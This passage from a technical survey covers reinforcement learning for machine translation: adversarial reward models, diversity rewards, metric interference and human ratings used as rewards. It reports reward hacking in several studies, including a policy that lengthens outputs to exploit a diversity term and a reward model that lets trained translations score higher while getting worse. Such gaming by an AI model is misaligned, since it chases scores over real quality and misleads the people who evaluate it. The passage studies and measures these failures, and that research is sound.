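RIVAL therefore alternates between the two models, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce convincing examples and another learns to detect them. Its objective is

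$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_{\pi})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_{\text{strong}})\right]$$

Here $y_\pi$ is a translation by the current policy $\pi$, and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is one by the stronger translator. In one step, the reward model $r$ learns to widen the gap between their scores, using new translations from the policy and some from earlier rounds. In the next, GRPO trains the policy to close the gap. If the policy has learned to invent content, the translations that contain it become negative examples for the next reward model.

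The table gives results on the subtitles. GPT-4o's accuracy rating for its own translations was 3.99.

| Model | Accuracy, rated by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| GRPO with the first reward model | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| After one update of the reward model | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| After two updates | 3.06 | 66.49 |

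After one update, the model outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. After the second, accuracy fell while CometKiwi rose, so retraining did not reliably keep the reward aligned with quality. GPT-4o is also a questionable judge, because the reward model had learned to give GPT-4o's translations higher scores.

Li and colleagues then added a second output to the reward model that predicts BLEU. In tests on WMT data, both BLEU and CometKiwi rose with each round. For English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 31.5 to 34.8, then 38.6, then 39.4. They credit the BLEU prediction with making training more stable, but the switch from subtitles to WMT text could also explain the difference. On English to German, which was not in the training data, BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.3 over the same rounds, though fine-tuning lowered it more, to 22.2. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each round retrains a 72-billion-parameter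 reward model.

Comparative rewards such as GRRM avoid some of these failures without retraining, though not when every translation in a group is bad.

### Rewarding variety in literary translation

A reward can also lower quality without producing obvious errors. In literary translation, a model may settle on safe, common words that score well on BLEU and COMET. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör tried to prevent this by rewarding differences between the samples in a GRPO group. They trained Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters on books in Turkish, German and English, using the reward

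$$r=0.3\,\text{BLEU}+0.4\,\text{COMET}+0.2\,r_{\text{div}}+0.1\,r_{\text{len}}$$

One version of the diversity term $r_{\text{div}}$ is one minus the sample's average BLEU against the other samples in the group. The other version measures how much the sample adds to the group's share of distinct word pairs.

In early experiments, the model exploited the diversity term by writing longer translations, which contain more distinct word pairs. To counter this, the length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is set to $-\left|\ln(l/l_{\text{ref}})\right|$, where $l$ is the length of the output and $l_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the reference, and it never goes below −2. An output twice as long as the reference and one that is half as long both lose 0.69 before weighting.

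To isolate the effect of diversity, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör replaced the first version of the diversity term with a constant zero and kept everything else the same. In German-to-English translation, the term raised MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, from 113.7 to 127.1 and lowered BLEU from 28.5 to 27.6. COMET and BLEURT hardly changed.

The gains for English to Turkish look much larger but are less reliable. MTLD was 1,086 with a diversity weight of 0.2 and 133 with 0.1. With a weight of 0.3, it was 182 or more than 1,000, depending on how the researchers weighted BLEU and COMET. Each result comes from one training run, and Yule's I, another measure of vocabulary, changed far less. MTLD therefore seems too unstable to show how much the Turkish vocabulary improved.

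Too much weight on diversity makes translations worse. At a weight of 0.6, BLEU fell from 9.0 to 3.3 and BLEURT from 0.632 to 0.544, because the model chose unusual words at the expense of meaning. The diversity term also rewards differences between several translations of the same sentence, but a reader sees only one. The study has no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether readers find the translations richer.

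### Why the training metric cannot judge the result

Even without a collapse, a metric used in training overstates the improvement. Training favours translations that the metric overrates, so the metric's errors no longer average out to zero. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. The term covers any use of the same or related metrics for both development and evaluation.

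Evaluating with a different metric avoids falsely raised scores only if its errors are unrelated to those of the metric used in training. Suppose the two metrics have normally distributed errors with the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If training falsely raises the first metric's score by 2 points, it also raises the second's by about 1 point on average. Learned metrics often share training data and pretrained networks, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

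Pombal and colleagues tested data filtering and MBR decoding, but not reinforcement learning. In the MBR experiment, a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower translated from English to Chinese, and a metric chose among 20 candidates per sentence:

| Decoding method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

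Each learned metric gave the highest score to the system that used it. To measure the distortion, Pombal and colleagues compared these gains with those from switching from the 7-billion-parameter Tower to the 70-billion-parameter version, which did not involve a metric. COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had become better or worse for more than 70% of sentences after the switch to the larger model, and for about 63% with MBR decoding using COMET. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. A difference of that size normally means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time, but that rule no longer applies once the metric has been used to choose the translations.

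Data filtering had a milder effect. Models trained on data selected with a particular metric generally scored best on that metric and closely related ones. Filtering scored better than random selection on most metrics, but these scores could not establish which filter was best.

*Mending the Holes* reports results that may show the same effect in reinforcement learning. Before training, LLaMAX3 was 7.1 spBLEU points and 6.3 xCOMET points behind the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200. Training with the MetricX-based reward closed less than a third of the spBLEU gap but the entire xCOMET gap, so some of the xCOMET gain may be inflated. The comparison is imperfect because the xCOMET average covers only the languages it supports.

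In WMT's 2024 evaluation, a Tower system that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. Pombal and colleagues measured how well different metrics agreed with human judgments when comparing Tower with other systems. Their measure accounts for how certain each ranking is, and 1 means perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, although the system had used it to choose translations. The related metrics XCOMET and MetricX scored 0.820 and 0.822, so switching to either would not have helped. chrF is much less closely related to COMET but scored only 0.596, so independence alone does not make a metric useful.

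Their proposed correction, MINTADJUST, estimates the COMET score a system would have received without interference. It is trained to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose, and its prediction then replaces the affected system's COMET score. With the standard set of metrics, agreement with human rankings was still 0.828, and in comparisons with the strongest systems it rose only from 0.678 to 0.685. A version using only reference-based metrics reached 0.851, but the researchers found it by comparing several combinations on the same test data. The correction also relies on metrics that may themselves be inflated, so it cannot replace human ratings.

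## Human ratings as rewards and as verdicts on trained systems

Because every automatic metric has errors that training can exploit, researchers have also used human ratings. Some have used them as the reward, while others have kept an automatic reward and asked people to judge the trained model. Human ratings are scarce and noisy, which makes both uses difficult.

### Learning from one rating of one translation

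A user who rates a translation online gives the training algorithm one score for one output. This rules out GRPO, minimum risk training and the leave-one-out baseline, which need scores for several translations of the same sentence, and self-critical training, which needs a score for the greedy output as well as the sampled one. Of the methods in earlier sections, only REINFORCE with a running-average baseline or a critic can still be used.

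Nguyen and colleagues first tried the actor-critic algorithm of Bahdanau and colleagues, which estimates a value for every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. The critic in that algorithm used the reference translation and a shaped reward after each word, neither of which is available from a single rating. They switched to a critic that predicts only the final rating from the words so far, and used its prediction as a baseline.

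The ratings were simulated, using smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the expert's true opinion. After one pass through about 166,000 sentences from translated talks, with one rating each, test-set BLEU had risen by 1.8 points for German to English and 0.9 for Chinese to English. Ordinary training on the same sentences with reference translations raised it by 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. More than 95% of these sentences had already appeared in pretraining, so the comparison probably understates the value of references for new text.

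They then distorted the ratings in three ways and measured how much of the gain in average sentence BLEU survived. Rounding the scores to six levels did no harm, and even with only two levels the models gained at least a point. They based the noise on the spread of scores from crowd workers who had rated 7,200 translations for WMT, where a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Adding a fifth of that variance made no difference, while adding all of it cut the gain by about 30%. To imitate harsh or generous raters, they raised each score to a power. Very generous raters reduced the gain by at most 7%, and the harshest ones by up to 35%.

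Random rating errors leave the expected gradient unchanged and add variance. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the added variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2\right]$$

In the three-sentence example, the expectation is 0.54, so errors of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 raise the total variance from 0.043 to 0.092. The algorithm then needs about twice as many ratings for the same precision.

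Systematic errors do not average out. If raters regularly overlook omissions in fluent sentences, the gradient pushes the model towards omitting content. The simulated raters had no such habits, so these results apply only to raters who are imprecise or skewed but still rank translations correctly on average.

### The 2017 bandit task

The WMT task that Sharaf and colleagues entered also simulated its ratings. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon and Heidelberg University set it up. Systems trained mostly on news and parliamentary text had to translate about 1.3 million German product descriptions into English, one at a time. After each translation, the server returned the translation's sentence-level BLEU against a hidden reference.

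The main score was the total reward over the whole run, so it included the poor translations a system produced while exploring. Averaged per sentence, a neural model scored 17.1 BLEU without learning from the feedback and 18.3 when it did learn. But a version that also subtracted a running average of the rewards scored only 16.4, and the best statistical learner scored slightly below its own starting model.

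The highest average, 19.1, came from a University of Maryland system that did not use the feedback. Its developers had collected source sentences from the task and selected the general training data most similar to them. A neural model trained on the hidden references averaged 60.1, although it was scored on the same sentences it had trained on. Each rating therefore carried far less information than a reference, and better data selection raised the average more than learning from 1.3 million ratings did.

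### Star ratings from eBay customers

Real ratings proved harder to use. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

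One translated title for a packet of bean seeds averaged one star from customers and 4.66 from annotators. The customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

The researchers started from a model that had never seen product titles and trained it on the log in several ways:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
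| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations as references | 34.47 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Real ratings helped no more than random ones. The 6-point gains came from imitating the existing eBay system's translations of titles, and choosing the translations with five stars made no significant difference.

A reward model trained on the human star ratings did no better. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with held-out ratings, compared with 0.87 when the same network was trained to predict BLEU. The reward model overrated translations with major faults, so using it in training led to reward hacking. The predicted rating rose, but so did the edit-distance error (TER), from 57.6 to 64.3.

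Customers' behaviour was a better signal than their ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded each word in the title that also appeared in the search. For example, a customer searching for "candado" (padlock) might see a title with "cerradura" (lock), and the reward would favour "candado". Compared with imitating the logged titles, using this reward raised measured overlap with searches from 63.2% to 68.1% and BLEU from 34.39 to 34.52. The reward changed the word choices it targeted, but it contributed very little to the overall BLEU gain of 6 points.

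### Five-point scores and pairwise choices

The eBay result could be due to careless customers or to the difficulty of the task. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings under better conditions, from university students who knew German and English. The students judged 800 translations of sentences from talks. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better of two translations or stated no preference.

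The students found comparing two translations slightly easier than scoring one, as is often assumed, but they agreed with each other about as much on either task. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for choices. Adjusting the scores for each student's average and spread raised the alpha for scores to 0.28.

Choices have no such correction, and a choice between two similarly bad translations is close to arbitrary. The researchers had picked pairs with large differences in chrF, which should have made choosing easier. Keeping only the most self-consistent students raised alpha to 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for choices, but this compares eight people with five.

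The next step was to adapt a general translation model to the talks. The researchers either trained on the 800 logged ratings directly or first trained a reward model on them and let it score new samples. They repeated each experiment with scores computed from BLEU in place of human ratings:

| Source of the reward | BLEU with simulated ratings | BLEU with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
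| 800 logged ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on scores | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| New score for every sample | 32.5 | |

The reward model trained on scores more than doubled the gain from using the ratings directly. Replacing the human ratings with noise-free scores made almost no difference, so with ratings this reliable, the main limit was how many there were. Unlimited scores based on reference translations added 5.5 points.

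The 800 ratings may not account for all of the improvement. To prevent overfitting, the reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which made up about four fifths of the training batches. The main results include no reward model trained on BLEU scores alone, so it's unclear how much the human ratings added.

### Why reward models replaced raw ratings

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explain why companies rarely update a live system from ratings as they arrive. Users can be mistaken or malicious, and a bad update reaches everyone. The safer course is to log the ratings and train later. The standard objective for a log of $N$ translations is

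$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is the probability with which the old system chose that translation. The division corrects for translations that the old system produced more often than others. But a live service normally shows only its most likely translation, so $\mu$ is 1 and the log contains no alternatives to compare.

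The objective also has a bad optimum. Because no rating is negative, the objective is highest when the model gives a probability of 1 to every logged translation with a rating above zero, even one rated 0.1. Subtracting the average rating fixes this but adds no information about other translations. In the three-sentence example, a service that always shows A never collects a rating for B, so its log can't show that B is better.

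A reward model can score B even though nobody has rated it. It can also score many samples per sentence, which makes minimum risk training and GRPO possible again, and fitting it to many ratings averages out some of the raters' random errors. But the reward model also adds a new source of systematic error, and in 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured this trade-off.

Today's neural metrics are reward models of this kind, so a system trained with COMET or MetricX as its reward learns from human judgments indirectly and runs the same risk of systematic error.

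### What raters thought of Google's 2016 system

Wu and colleagues at Google trained their models by maximum likelihood until they stopped improving, then refined them by reinforcement learning, with GLEU as the reward, a 15-sample baseline and a small likelihood term. Averaged over eight models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. When the eight models were combined, refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 for French and from 26.20 to 26.30 for German.

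Part of the French gain overlapped with the gain from improving the decoder. On the development data, refinement added 1.7 points with plain beam search but only 0.8 with the best length and coverage corrections.

People then rated the combined French models on 500 examples, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. The average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, and the two systems differed only in that stage. Google's team suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU did not match what people value.

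An older phrase-based system in the same test scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points below the unrefined neural system. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained through refinement should raise the rating by about 0.14. The paper gives no margin of error, but if the difference between the two ratings of an example has a standard deviation of 1, the margin for 500 examples is about 0.09. A true gain of 0.14 would then be unlikely to appear as the observed loss of 0.02. This suggests that BLEU gains from training on a similar score improved ratings less than other BLEU gains, although this rough estimate relies on a comparison between two very different kinds of system.

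### Professional ratings of TranslateGemma

Google returned to reinforcement learning for translation with rewards based largely on learned metrics. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open models made from Gemma 3 in two stages. The first stage fine-tuned Gemma 3 on human translations and on translations by Gemini, many of them selected with MetricX. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined MetricX without references, a model that marks errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model.

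Professional translators marked errors in passages of up to 12 sentences from WMT's 2025 test. One person rated all the systems' translations of a given passage. Lower scores are better, and B stands for billion parameters:

| Languages | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Difference between these two | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
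| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

In the human evaluation, the larger model was better than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, about level in the two with German as the target, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. MetricX had shown an improvement in all 55 pairs of an earlier test set, including English to German. The section on the human evaluation gives neither the number of passages nor a significance test. The comparison also covers both training stages, so it can't show what reinforcement learning added.

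The metrics and the translators disagreed more clearly about the smaller model. On the 55 pairs, it scored above the much larger Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET. The translators rated it worse in seven of the ten pairs, better in two and equal in one. The two evaluations used different texts and mostly different language pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement. But inflated metric scores are also a likely cause, because MetricX was used both to select the training data and as a reward, and COMET is closely related to MetricX.

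### How often people confirmed the metric gains

The table lists comparisons in which people judged a model before and after training with a sentence-level reward. Most appeared in earlier sections.

| Study | Languages and sample | Metric gain | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2015 | Chinese–English, 100 sentences | 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU | better |
| Wu and colleagues, 2016 | English–French, 500 examples | 0.8 BLEU | no difference |
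| *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, 2026 | English–Traditional Chinese, 50 pairs | 3.9 or 5.1 chrF++ | better |
| The same | English to Turkish, Bengali and Polish, 50 pairs each | 0.4 to 2 chrF++ | no significant preference |
| *DeepTrans*, 2026 | English–Chinese literature, 200 sentences | 8.7 points from GPT-4o | better |
| *Mending the Holes*, 2026 | Azerbaijani–Portuguese and English–Kannada | 2.2 spBLEU on average over all languages | better in both |

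Human raters confirmed the gain in five of the nine language pairs and did not clearly prefer the original model in any. The four unconfirmed gains were all small, at 2 points or less on BLEU or chrF++. The ratings therefore support the larger improvements but leave the smaller ones uncertain. Nine pairs from five studies are weak evidence of how often raters would confirm such gains in general, especially since researchers choose which languages to test.

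Small samples explain some of the failures to confirm improvements with human ratings. With 50 pairs and no ties, a preference is statistically significant only if raters choose the same model at least 33 times. If people truly preferred the trained model 60% of the time, a test with 50 pairs would detect this only about a quarter of the time, while a test with 500 pairs would almost always detect it.

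As models improve, differences in their quality become harder to separate from disagreement among raters. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tries to reduce that noise by asking an annotator to review and correct existing error marks, made by a person or a program. WMT still treats human evaluation as the final authority. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published rankings based on automatic metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but warned that these might favour systems that use a metric to choose their outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace the automatic rankings.

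*PAMT* used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to mark translation errors because human annotation at the scale it needed was too expensive. On 3,000 examples that people had annotated for WMT in 2024, DeepSeek-V3's judgments of whether an error was present matched theirs 87.5% of the time. Those examples did not come from the model that *PAMT* trained, so the check does not show whether the judgments would match as often on translations produced after reinforcement learning.
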